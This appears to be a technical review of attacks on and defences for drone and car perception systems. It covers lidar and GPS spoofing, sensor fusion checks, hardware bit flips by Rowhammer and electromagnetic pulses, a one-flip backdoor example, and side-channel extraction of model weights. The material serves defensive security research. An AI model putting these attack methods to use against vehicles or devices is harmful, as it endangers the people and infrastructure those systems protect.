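A plain sheet can hide a pylon from a drone's camera, but a lidar would still measure a solid object in the drone's path. Checking one source against another forces an attacker to fool both in ways that agree, but only if the sources fail independently. A second camera of the same type beside the first adds little protection, because the same glare or painted pattern will usually affect both.

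### Attacks on cameras and lidar

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras into three groups: changing the scene (for example, with an adversarial patch), shining light into the camera while it records, and altering the camera itself. A deliberately scratched lens stays with the vehicle, so to find it the operator has to inspect the camera rather than the roadside.

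Light can blind a camera or distort its image. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a wide laser beam blinded a small test vehicle's depth camera. The attack was meant to impair the vehicle's obstacle detection and braking. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) examines attacks on cameras that merge several exposures into one picture. It measured how light pulses changed the brightness of images from an iPhone 16 Pro and a Raspberry Pi camera.

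A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An attacker can send false pulses to create points where there is nothing, or to drown out the real echoes so that an object disappears. Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which makes it hard to place false points accurately. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which means sending pulses at intervals that the sensor can recognise as its own.

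Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that can follow the lidar on an approaching car from 110 metres away. With the car driving at 60 km/h, they hid a pedestrian from one newer lidar at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time at distances between 10 and 40 metres.

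The results for a lidar with pulse fingerprinting are less clear. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never found them with it. Between 20 and 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, a popular open-source program. The vehicle hit an inflatable mock car at 5 km/h, and in another test it stopped for a wall that did not exist. It used an older lidar to detect obstacles, so the crash doesn't show what a car that also relied on cameras and radar would have done. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists several conditions for such an attack to cause a collision, including that the car gives its lidar more weight than its other sensors.

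Attackers may not need a laser to fool lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to add phantom obstacles and hide real ones, both in physical experiments and with Autoware. Pulse fingerprinting would probably not help, since a mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses.

### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. A spoofer transmits stronger imitations, and the receiver follows those instead. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) points out that civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin.

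Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) used an inexpensive radio to deceive commercial units that cars and roadside equipment use to exchange messages, as described in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*. They simulated journeys at 90, 145 and 200 km/h, and the attack went undetected. They calculate that it would work over roughly 91 to 547 metres. Europe's Galileo satellites offer a way to authenticate signals, but Jiménez and colleagues say the use of this method in vehicle communication is at a very early stage.

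A false position that changes slowly is harder to notice than a sudden jump. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes an attack on a simulated drone running PX4, an open-source autopilot. Within 35 seconds, the drone's estimated position was wrong by about 0.00035 degrees, or 39 metres in the north–south direction, and the autopilot's consistency check never raised an alarm. This drift of 1.1 m/s is close to the illustrative rate for the inspection drone. The researchers fed the false values straight into the simulation and had to predict the autopilot's internal estimate, so doing the same by radio would be harder.

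One defence is to compare the distance travelled according to the satellites with the distance according to the vehicle's own motion sensors. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, track how the gap between the two develops over time. On two of three sets of real driving data, their method reached F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98. (An F1 score is high only if a detector finds most attacks and most of its alarms are correct.)

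An attacker who knows about this check can try to satisfy it. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false route can escape detection if it fits both the car's real movements and the road network. In a city with a regular street grid, for instance, the false route could make the same turns one block away.

Small shifts are also hard to detect because ordinary errors are just as large. In the tests in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025), positions were mostly wrong by 3 to 10 metres without any attack. According to the *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, most defences for single drones ignore shifts of up to 10 metres for this reason. A 10-metre shift is as large as the inspection drone's distance from the power line.

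Vehicles can also find their position by comparing lidar scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that false laser pulses can shift this estimate too, even in cities and buildings with many distinctive features. The paper's defence uses inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation without relying on any outside signal that a laser could imitate. Inertial estimates drift over time, so they are better for detecting a sudden disagreement with the other sensors than for replacing those sensors for long.

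### When two sensors fail together

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pylons. If their failures are independent, both miss one pylon in 10,000. But if 1% of pylons stand in thick fog, where each sensor independently misses half of them, both miss about one in 400, which is 25 times as many.

Besides fog, sensor faults can come from ageing hardware, software errors, poor calibration or a combination of causes, according to Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They have released a toolkit that can add 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar data, so developers can test what happens when several occur together. They also note that combining sensors can hide a fault without identifying the sensor responsible. If two sensors disagree, the drone can detect that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault.

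Attackers can make the sensors agree on a false object. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added false cars and pedestrians to 400 recorded street scenes, with the image and the lidar points in matching positions. The perception system accepted 85.5% of them as real. They inserted the data digitally instead of building the two synchronised devices that a real attack would need. They took the false objects from real scenes, so a good detector ought to recognise them. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if an attack on both sensors succeeded, but gives little evidence of how hard that attack would be on a moving car.

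*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few targeted the step that combines data from the sensors. It is therefore hard to say how much protection that step gives against an attacker who has studied it.

### Infrared as a fallback

GuardAI combines an ordinary camera with an infrared camera, which can detect warm objects in the dark. A separate YOLOv10 detector processes each image and draws boxes around the objects it finds. The system then compares the boxes using their intersection over union (IoU):

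IoU = area that both boxes cover / total area that the two boxes cover

If the IoU of the camera's box and the infrared box is above 0.5, the system assumes that they show the same object and keeps only the infrared box. Otherwise, it keeps both. Two boxes of equal size must share more than two-thirds of their area to exceed 0.5. Pikoulis and colleagues describe this rule, but earlier in their report they write that the system keeps the camera's box instead.

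The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on DroneVehicle, a set of paired colour and infrared images taken from drones. mAP is a detector's precision score averaged over the types of object.

| Test | Camera only | Infrared only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, Savva and colleagues | 39.9% | – | 53.3% |
| Random noise, Savva and colleagues | 16.2% | – | 20.9% |
| Random noise, Pikoulis and colleagues | 20.3% | 27.5% | 28.4% |

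Adding infrared to the camera improved accuracy in every test but did not make the system proportionally more resistant to noise. Under noise, the combined system kept 39% of its clean score, while the camera alone kept 41%.

One likely reason is that the fallback was damaged too. Pikoulis and colleagues describe adding noise to both images, with separate settings for each. The rule also keeps every unmatched box, including mistakes that noise causes in the camera image. In their test, adding the camera to infrared raised the share of real objects found from 91.2% to 93.3%, but lowered the share of boxes that were correct from 66.5% to 51.8%.

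Keeping unmatched boxes makes it harder to hide an object, because the attacker has to fool both detectors. But an attacker can still create a false obstacle by fooling only one of them. Requiring both detectors to agree would make false obstacles harder to create, but it would also make real objects easier to hide, and a drone would fail to see any pylon that either camera missed.

The noise in these tests was Gaussian, with random values drawn from a bell curve. It imitates a deteriorating sensor and was not optimised to mislead the detectors. Pikoulis and colleagues also tried a patch designed to work in both colour and infrared. It suppressed detection by each camera and by the combined system, although it affected infrared detection somewhat less. The patch attack is more relevant to security than the noise, but they report no scores for it. They plan to test optimised pixel noise and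 more patches, and to add a module that detects attacks in progress.

### Matching the ground with a satellite image

GuardAI checks a drone's position against a satellite photograph, a method called cross-view geo-localisation. The software takes the position from satellite navigation and the heading from the drone's motion sensors, then fetches a square of satellite imagery, or tile, centred on that position. A neural network called MASt3R looks for points that appear in both the tile and the drone's camera image. It accepts a pair only if each point is the other's best match, which removes many false matches between similar-looking roofs or trees.

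The software then looks for the heading and position that best explain the matches. It predicts where a point in the drone's image should appear on the tile:

pₛ = s × R(ψ) × A × (p_d − c_d) + cₛ + t

Here p_d is the point in the drone's image and c_d is the centre of that image. R(ψ) rotates the point by the heading ψ, A and s adjust the scale, and cₛ is the centre of the tile. The remaining shift, t, is the correction to the reported position. If each pixel of the tile covers 0.3 metres and t is 20 pixels, the reported position was 6 metres off. The software minimises the distance between the predicted points and the matched ones, giving less weight to outliers.

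Pikoulis and colleagues tested this on images from a drone over a university campus. They added errors of up to 10 metres and 15 degrees to the drone's precisely measured positions and headings. In the three cases they show, the position error fell from 7.5 to 5.6 metres, 7.3 to 0.9 metres and 8.7 to 3.3 metres. The heading error barely improved in the third case, from 14.6 to 13.1 degrees. Across their samples, position error fell by about 50% on average. Savva and colleagues report a 26% reduction for drones that started 10 metres off.

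These early results are promising, but an ordinary receiver is usually accurate to 2–5 metres without interference, so only the second case is clearly more accurate. A campus also has buildings and paths that are easy to match. A power line through forest or farmland may have far fewer landmarks, and fields can look quite different between seasons.

For cars, the method compares onboard camera views with the satellite tile. The researchers tested it on recordings from Michigan. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

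| Initial error | Reduction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 71% | 1.5 m |
| 8 m | Over 66% | Under 2.7 m |
| 10 m | 50% | 5 m |
| 15 m | About 20% | 12 m |

On a second route, the method reduced the 5-metre error by only 50%, and Pikoulis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet adapt well to new surroundings. Larger errors are also harder for it to correct, and they are more dangerous.

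This weakness is partly built in, because the software chooses the tile using the reported position, which may be false. The drone's tiles are large enough to include its true position if the error is no more than 10–15 metres. If a spoofer moves the reported position by 200 metres, the tile shows the wrong place and the match should be poor. The software also limits how far it can move the position, so any answer will be close to the false one. A poor match could serve as an alarm, but GuardAI has not reported how reliably a poor match distinguishes spoofing from bad light or an outdated photograph.

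A safer design would choose the tile from the last confirmed position and the drone's measured movement since then. At the 1.1 m/s drift in the PX4 simulation, the true position would leave the tolerated range after 9 to 14 seconds, so the drone would have to complete a check before then. Pikoulis and colleagues plan to combine the matching with motion tracking from the camera and inertial sensors, and to follow several possible positions from one image to the next.

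They also propose cleaning both images before matching them, in case someone has manipulated one. VisionGuard takes 3.1 seconds per image, which is far too slow for avoiding obstacles but could be acceptable for a position check every few seconds, if the drone adds the distance it has flown in the meantime.

### Comparing two readings of one image

A system can also compare two models' predictions for the same image. An object detector draws labeled boxes, while a segmentation model labels every pixel. For each box, GuardAI's multi-task consistency check finds the most common pixel label inside it and compares this with the detector's label. The image's score reflects how many boxes have matching labels, so eight matches out of ten could give a score of 0.8.

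Pikoulis and colleagues attacked one of the two tasks and measured how the score changed. The score often fell sharply even when the detector's accuracy stayed fairly high, so the check can reveal some attacks that an accuracy test would miss. They report no detection or false-alarm rates. The check needs no retraining, so it is easy to add to a system that already runs both models.

However, the two models process the same pixels and often share their first layers, so their failures are far from independent. An attacker could try to make both models label a pylon as a tree. Pikoulis and colleagues say they have not yet tested attacks that deliberately keep the models in agreement, and call such tests the most critical next step.

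The score can also stay perfect when a pattern makes the detector miss a pylon completely, because there is no box to compare. Looking for large labelled areas without a box would catch some of these cases. Correct detections of thin objects could count as disagreements, because most pixels inside a box around a diagonal cable or a lattice pylon show sky or trees.

### Drones and cars that share what they see

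In collaborative perception, vehicles send each other data about the objects they have detected, or a compressed version of their sensor data. A car can then learn about a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, and one drone can warn another about a cable hidden by glare. However, each vehicle has to trust information that it cannot fully check.

The units that Jiménez and colleagues tested regularly broadcast their position to others, so a car with a spoofed receiver would send out a false position even if its driver had no intent to deceive. A digital signature would show who sent the message but not whether the position was correct.

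An attacker can do more damage with small changes to real data than with obvious fabrications. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a malicious vehicle that slightly shifts the reported position of a real car, so that an approaching car can seem to be moving out of the way. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. The paper's own method, which concentrates on objects that affect the driving decision, caught 58–84% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a car ran this check ten times a second, it would get a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it would need further evidence before reacting to an alarm.

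Some defences exclude a participant whose data disagrees with the others', and an attacker can also turn these defences against honest vehicles. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), an attacker places physical objects so that one chosen car perceives the scene differently from the others. The defence then ignores that car's data or gives it less weight, even though the data may include the only clear view of a hazard. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the perception model and the defence, which they might get from a stolen device.

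GuardAI's contribution to cooperation is a situational awareness score for a team. It first scores each agent, such as a drone:

A = (w_T × T + w_PE × PE + w_X × X) × success

T measures how quickly the agent responded, PE measures how well it perceived the event, and X covers other performance indicators. The weights w add up to 1. The success factor ranges from 0 to 1, so a fast response that fails completely scores 0. For a whole event, the system takes a weighted sum of the agents' scores and multiplies it by factors for agreement, timing, fit with the situation, relevance and robustness. Each factor has an exponent that controls how strongly it affects the result. A final factor is 0 if no agent detected the event.

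Suppose two drones with equal weights score 0.9 and 0.7, giving a base score of 0.8. If their agreement is 0.5 and every other factor is 1, the team scores 0.4. Raising the exponent on agreement to 2 lowers the score to 0.2. The low score is a sign that the drones disagree, but it can't be used to tell which one is right.

PE also checks for altered images. One version of the check shrinks an image to 8 × 8 grey squares, records in one bit whether each square is brighter than the average, and counts how many of the 64 bits differ from those of a reference image. A patch 64 pixels wide would cover only about an eighth of one square in a high-definition image, so it might not change any bits. Pikoulis and colleagues describe tests that compare each altered image with its original, but a drone in flight has no clean original of the scene in front of it.

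Pikoulis and colleagues have written software for the team score but report no results from it. The score seems best suited to exercises, where the organisers know what happened and can judge whether an action succeeded. In flight, nobody can tell the system about a cable that every drone missed, and drones with identical models could all miss it and still agree with one another. Adding one drone with a different type of sensor would probably reveal more than adding several identical drones.

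## Keeping the computation correct when hardware fails

Comparing sensors doesn't help if the computer that processes their data makes a mistake. A drone can have a clean lens, a working lidar and a correct position and still miss a pylon because one stored neural network weight has changed.

### Where wrong bits come from

A soft error is a wrong bit in undamaged hardware. Rewriting the bit corrects it, but until then the device computes with the wrong value. The best-known cause is radiation. A particle passing through a chip can leave enough charge in a memory cell to flip its bit. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) also lists heat, ageing and low supply voltage as causes. Ageing and low voltage slow a chip's transistors, so a circuit may not finish a calculation before the next step uses the result. Edge devices are especially prone to these timing errors because their designers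 often lower the voltage to save power.

Attackers can cause similar errors on purpose. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away and has to be refreshed many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh. The program doesn't need permission to write to the data it changes. An attacker with physical access to the device can instead use a small coil to send a short electromagnetic pulse into a chip. The pulse induces currents in the chip's wiring, which can change stored bits or disrupt a calculation.

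### Why most flips do nothing

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits and how the device stores numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits adds 128, which raises the exponent to 254 and the weight to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by only 0.00000006.

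The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping any other bit leaves such a weight within that range, so only about one random flip in 32 makes a weight enormous. If the top exponent bit flips in a weight between 1 and 2, the weight becomes "not a number" (NaN), a code for an invalid result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one such weight can corrupt every later layer.

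Quantized weights are usually 8-bit integers, in which the top bit counts as −128. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives −128 + 5 = −123. With a step of 0.0078, the weight changes from about 0.04 to −0.96. The error is large, but other weights in the network may be just as large, and no flip can produce a value near 10^38.

In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) flipped random bits in a small image classifier with about 600,000 weights. Ten flips cut accuracy by 73 percentage points in one of three runs with 32-bit weights and had no effect in the other two. One run survived 200 flips, about six of which should have hit a top exponent bit. It may have survived because the network replaces negative results with zero, so a flip that makes a weight hugely negative might only switch off one filter. After 500 flips, all three runs had lost 62 to 74 points.

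The 8-bit and 4-bit integer versions lost almost no accuracy even after 500 bit flips. But five of the 18 corrupted models in an 8-bit floating-point version did no better than guessing, each time because a flip had produced a NaN. Using fewer bits therefore does not fully explain the protection, which also depends on using integers.

### What an electromagnetic pulse does

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, tested four image classifiers in four number formats. For each of 352 pieces of the models, they loaded the piece into a 4-megabyte memory chip, hit the chip with a single pulse, and ran the damaged model on a separate computer. Each pulse changed about 6–7.5% of the bits, or at least two million, far more than a stray particle would change.

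The table gives the accuracy of one network, VGG-11, after a pulse. It was about 68% before, and guessing would give 0.1%.

| Number format | First layers hit | Middle layers hit | Last layers hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| 8-bit integer | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| 4-bit integer | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

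The 8-bit model did better than the 32-bit one even though four times as many of its weights fit on the chip and were exposed to each pulse. The good result for 16-bit floating point comes from an unusually small last piece. But using integers did not protect any model when the pulse hit its first layers, since every later layer depends on them. VGG-11 also has one huge layer, and a pulse changed only about 0.6% of its weights. In ResNet-50, a more compact network, the 8-bit version's accuracy fell from 75% to 5% when the pulse hit its middle layers.

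The same team tested a complete accelerator in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026). The stick plugs into a USB port and runs neural networks for a small computer. The team removed its case, searched for the spots most sensitive to a pulse, then ran 1,536 trials at one of them, each with a single pulse and 512 images.

| Model | Time of pulse | No change | Smaller change | Collapse | Device failure |
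|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Before inference | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Before inference | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Before inference | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

The collapses are the most dangerous result because the stick kept returning answers and reported no error while its accuracy was below 5%. It stayed in this state until the researchers reloaded the model, which restored normal accuracy every time. A pulse could also cause a collapse while the stick was idle with a model loaded, so checking the weights only when loading them is not enough.

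These rates apply to a chosen spot on one device, with the coil almost touching the chip. When the researchers aimed at 2,750 random positions before inference, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. The experiment shows what someone holding the device could do, but it doesn't measure how often radiation or electrical interference would have the same effect on a drone in flight.

### Random flips and chosen flips

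An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which bits matter most, using the same kind of gradient used to choose which pixels to change. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack in which flipping 13 of a quantized ResNet-18's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Sateesan and Dushku's integer models survived 500 random flips. The networks differ, but the contrast shows why tolerance of random errors is weak evidence of security.

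In practice, attackers can flip only the bits in vulnerable memory cells. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, and it reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that a single bit flip reduced one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

That attack found only about 16 vulnerable bits per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction switched off. At that density, the memory holding a 10-megabyte model would contain roughly 700 to 3,800 bits that an attacker could flip, which makes it much easier to find a harmful one. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same processor. Jetson modules use a different type of memory, so these rates may not apply to them.

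Breier and colleagues note that a bit flip can also insert a backdoor, even after the model is in use. In principle, one flip can be enough. Suppose a weight of 0.75 connects a rarely active feature to the label "sky". Flipping the last exponent bit doubles the weight to 1.5, which is not suspiciously large. Ordinary images hardly activate the feature, so accuracy barely changes, but a pattern designed to activate it strongly could make the network label a pylon as sky.

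### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits calculated from the data. When the device reads the data, it repeats the calculation, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit is wrong. On the cards that Lin and colleagues studied, each block of 16 bytes has one check byte, which takes up 6.25% of the memory. The code can correct one wrong bit per block and detect two. Three or more wrong bits can look like a single error in another bit, and the hardware then flips that correct bit and reports nothing.

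Error correction protects well against accidental bit flips. A 10-megabyte model fills 625,000 blocks, so if 100 flips hit it at random, the chance that any two land in the same block is less than 1%. An attacker, however, can keep trying until several flips land in the same block. Across the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With error correction switched on, their attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on one card.

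Each of these errors shuts the card down until someone resets it. In a data centre that is a nuisance, but a drone could lose its obstacle detection in mid-air. Programs also keep using the wrong data for about 10 milliseconds after the error is detected, until the card shuts down. One attack used such errors to gain full control of a computer despite the error correction.

Stronger codes can correct more flipped bits, but correcting each additional one takes roughly eight more check bits per block. Correcting three would take about 24 check bits for every 128 bits of data, an overhead of 19%. Even then, error-correcting memory protects only stored data, so it can't detect a mistake the processor makes while multiplying.

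### Running the model more than once

A device can run the same calculation twice and compare the results. If they differ, a third run can settle which answer to use. This catches many brief errors in the processor, but it doubles or triples the work. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, two take 40, and the inspection drone misses its 33-millisecond deadline unless it carries a second processor.

Repeating the calculation on the same device also fails if the stored model is damaged, because both runs use the same weights and produce the same wrong answer. Running the Intel stick twice would therefore not have revealed its collapses. Kučerák and colleagues recommend using separate accelerators, either two to detect a disagreement or three to take a majority vote.

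They also suggest a check that needs less computation: periodically classify a stored reference image and compare the result with the known correct label. In 10 of the 22 collapses they examined closely, about 23% of images still received their usual label. A check using one reference image would therefore miss such a fault about 23% of the time, and a check using three would miss it about 1% of the time if their results were independent. If the drone ran this check once a second, it could fly 15 metres with a broken model before detecting the fault.

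A device that stops responding is easier to detect. A watchdog timer restarts the device if no answer arrives in time. A five-second limit suited the experiment, but the drone would fly 75 metres in that time.

### Limiting the range of activations

Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Before deployment, engineers can run the network on normal images and record the largest activation in each layer. During inference, the device replaces any activation above that maximum with either the maximum or zero. If a layer normally produces values up to 8 and a damaged weight produces 10^38, the next layer receives 8 or 0 instead, and the network may still give the right answer.

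Limiting activation values takes little more than one comparison per activation. The software must check for NaN separately, though, because ordinary comparisons with NaN are always false and a simple limit can let it through.

Range limits don't catch wrong values that fall within the normal range, such as those produced by the 8-bit weight that changed from 0.04 to −0.96. An attacker can look for bit flips that keep every activation within its limit. Rahaman and colleagues tested two range-limit methods against 1,000 random flips and report detection rates of 79% and 82%.

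### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a checksum can verify the result without repeating the whole multiplication. Suppose the inputs are A, the weights are B and the correct product is C:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A (inputs) | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B (weights) | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C (product) | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The rows of C must have the same totals, and they do: 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.

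If a flip changes the 22 in C to 30, the first row adds up to 49 instead of 41, so the error is in that row. To find the column, the device adds up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these sums by B to get the correct column sums of C, 62 and 72. The second column of C now adds up to 80, so the wrong number is in that column. It is 8 too high, so the device can correct it.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the two checks take another 2n². The checks therefore double the number of multiplications in this 2 × 2 example but add only 0.8% when n is 256. Their additions and comparisons require a little more work.

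The row sums of B should be computed before deployment. If the device computes them from weights that are already damaged, the check will pass as long as the multiplication is correct, even though the weights are wrong. With the original sums of 11 and 15, the check would also detect that the weight 6 had changed to 14.

An attacker can still choose bit flips that cancel out. In the second row of B, one flip changes 7 to 15 and another changes 8 to 0. The row still adds up to 15, so the check passes. The check can also miss small errors in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the check has to tolerate small differences. Integer arithmetic avoids this rounding problem.

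Other checksums cover the stored weights. Breier and colleagues describe RADAR, which keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. On ResNet-18 it detected 96.1% of attacks with about 1% more computation and 5.6 kilobytes of memory. RADAR also mixes up and masks the weights in each group, which makes it harder for an attacker to find bit flips that cancel out. HASHTAG uses cryptographic hashes instead. Both methods can detect a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged, but not an error that occurs during the calculation.

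### Monitoring how the model behaves

Checksums also flag harmless bit flips, a drawback on a satellite or remote sensor, where reloading the model may be difficult. BARE-AI and TERMon instead monitor the network's behavior for changes.

BARE-AI adds counters to an accelerator to record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations that are zero. A small classifier uses these statistics to decide whether an attack or a fault has altered the model. If so, BARE-AI identifies the layers that have changed most and replaces the most extreme weights in each with that layer's normal average.

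Rahaman and colleagues tested BARE-AI on image classifiers and language models. It detected 95–98% of bit flips in exponent bits and 90–93% in sign bits, but only 70–75% in fraction bits, where flips usually do less harm. They also tested it against attackers who knew which statistics it monitors and chose flips that kept those statistics normal. It still detected at least 93.8% of these attacks.

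Repairs were less consistent. After 15 flips, repair raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%. But when an attack reversed the signs of 100 large weights in another ResNet-18, repair raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. Changing a weight from 0.5 to −0.5 doesn't make it more extreme, so a filter for extreme values will often miss the change.

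Nobody has yet shown these detection rates on a chip. They come from counters imitated in software and a large combination of classifiers, but the overhead estimates are for a much smaller network designed to fit on the accelerator. That network would add an estimated 10% or so to inference time, less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to chip area. The false alarm rate was typically around 3–4%, which would mean about one false alarm a second at 30 frames a second if it applied to every frame.

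They argue that Rowhammer can't reach the monitor because the monitor uses a different type of memory, SRAM, inside the accelerator. But Breier and colleagues used a pulse to corrupt a chip that was also SRAM, so an attacker with physical access to the device might be able to disable the monitor as well as damage the model.

TERMon is simpler. It checks eight numbers for each image, including the average brightness, the largest activation in one layer and the network's confidence. If any of them falls outside the range that is normal for the predicted label, TERMon flags the image. It raises an alarm when it has flagged two of the last three images.

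Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on the small classifier described above. Ten of the 18 corrupted 32-bit models had lost 50 to 74 points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 67–100% of their images. For the other eight models, whose corruption was harmless, it flagged about 1% of images, the same as for an undamaged model. If flags were independent, even the hardest of the ten to detect would trigger an alarm within five frames about 90% of the time, but five frames would use up the inspection drone's entire braking allowance.

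At 30 frames a second, the two-of-three rule would also cause a false alarm roughly every two minutes. Requiring four flags in six frames would reduce this to about one every three and a half days but would slow detection. Both estimates are probably too optimistic for a drone, because one unusual scene could trigger several flags in a row.

TERMon makes its decision in hardware in two clock cycles, although the prototype still calculates the eight numbers in software. The tests used only random flips and did not cover attackers who know about TERMon, so the results support using it only against accidental faults.

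### Placing fragile layers on a more reliable chip

Some devices divide a neural network between two accelerators, usually to save time and energy. RAPID-DNN also accounts for bit errors when choosing the division. It corrupts one layer at a time to find the layers most sensitive to errors, then searches for a division that balances speed, energy and expected accuracy loss.

Debnath and colleagues simulated five image classifiers on two accelerator designs. With random flips in 10% of the values, RAPID-DNN raised average accuracy from 47.5% to 57.3%, while adding 2.4% to processing time and 3.3% to energy use. With flips in 1% of the values, the gain was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Even 1% is severe, since it means more than 100,000 wrong weights in ResNet-18. The benefit could therefore be negligible for a device with an occasional soft error.

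The simulation did not use measured failure rates for either accelerator, so a designer would first need to find out which real chip fails less often. It also excluded deliberate attacks.

The measurements of individual layers may be more useful than the placement itself. In ResNet-18, corrupting the first layer reduced accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 16 for the next most fragile layer. If the system has little time to spare, a designer could run only the first layer twice or give it stronger checksums. That would be sensible against random errors, but an attacker who knew which layer had the extra protection could target the others.

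## Protecting a device that an attacker can hold

An attacker who captures one drone can copy the model that the whole fleet runs. Attacks developed on that copy should then work on the other drones.

In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made manipulated images on one device and tried them on others, which they call a cross-node attack. Adversarial training stopped none of these attacks. A network with random elements stopped at most 5.19% of them, and only 0.78% when the attacker could try ten times.

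The zero for adversarial training is probably lower than the 65–66% robust accuracy that such classifiers kept against attackers who knew the model because the two figures count different images. If the test includes only images that already fooled the captured device, an identical device must fail on all of them. Adversarial training still makes such images harder to find, but it can't make the second drone safer than the captured one.

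### Ways to get the model out

The easiest way to steal a model from a device is to copy an unencrypted model file from storage or read it through a debugging connector that the manufacturer left active. Encrypting the file blocks this, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them. On many edge computers, the main processor and the accelerator share one memory, so anyone who controls the operating system can read the decrypted weights there. *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering all the weights of three networks this way on a Jetson AGX Xavier, without exploiting any software flaw.

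An attacker can imitate a model by querying it repeatedly, without access to the inside of the device. Huckelberry and colleagues trained a useful imitation with 50,000 queries. The remaining route is a side channel. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on how many bits change at each step, and therefore on the numbers it is processing. An attacker records these signals during many inferences on known inputs, predicts how they would vary for each possible value of a weight, and keeps the value whose prediction best fits the recordings.

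### What researchers have extracted from commercial chips

Two teams have measured how much the emissions of popular edge accelerators reveal:

| Chip | Recovered | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Google Edge TPU | Architecture, with 99.91% of layer settings correct | About 3 hours of computing per layer |
| Nvidia Jetson Nano | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers | 10 days of recording, 1–2 days of alignment, then 6 minutes per weight |
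| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | 316 weights from one layer | 1 day of recording, 1 day of alignment, then 5 minutes per weight |

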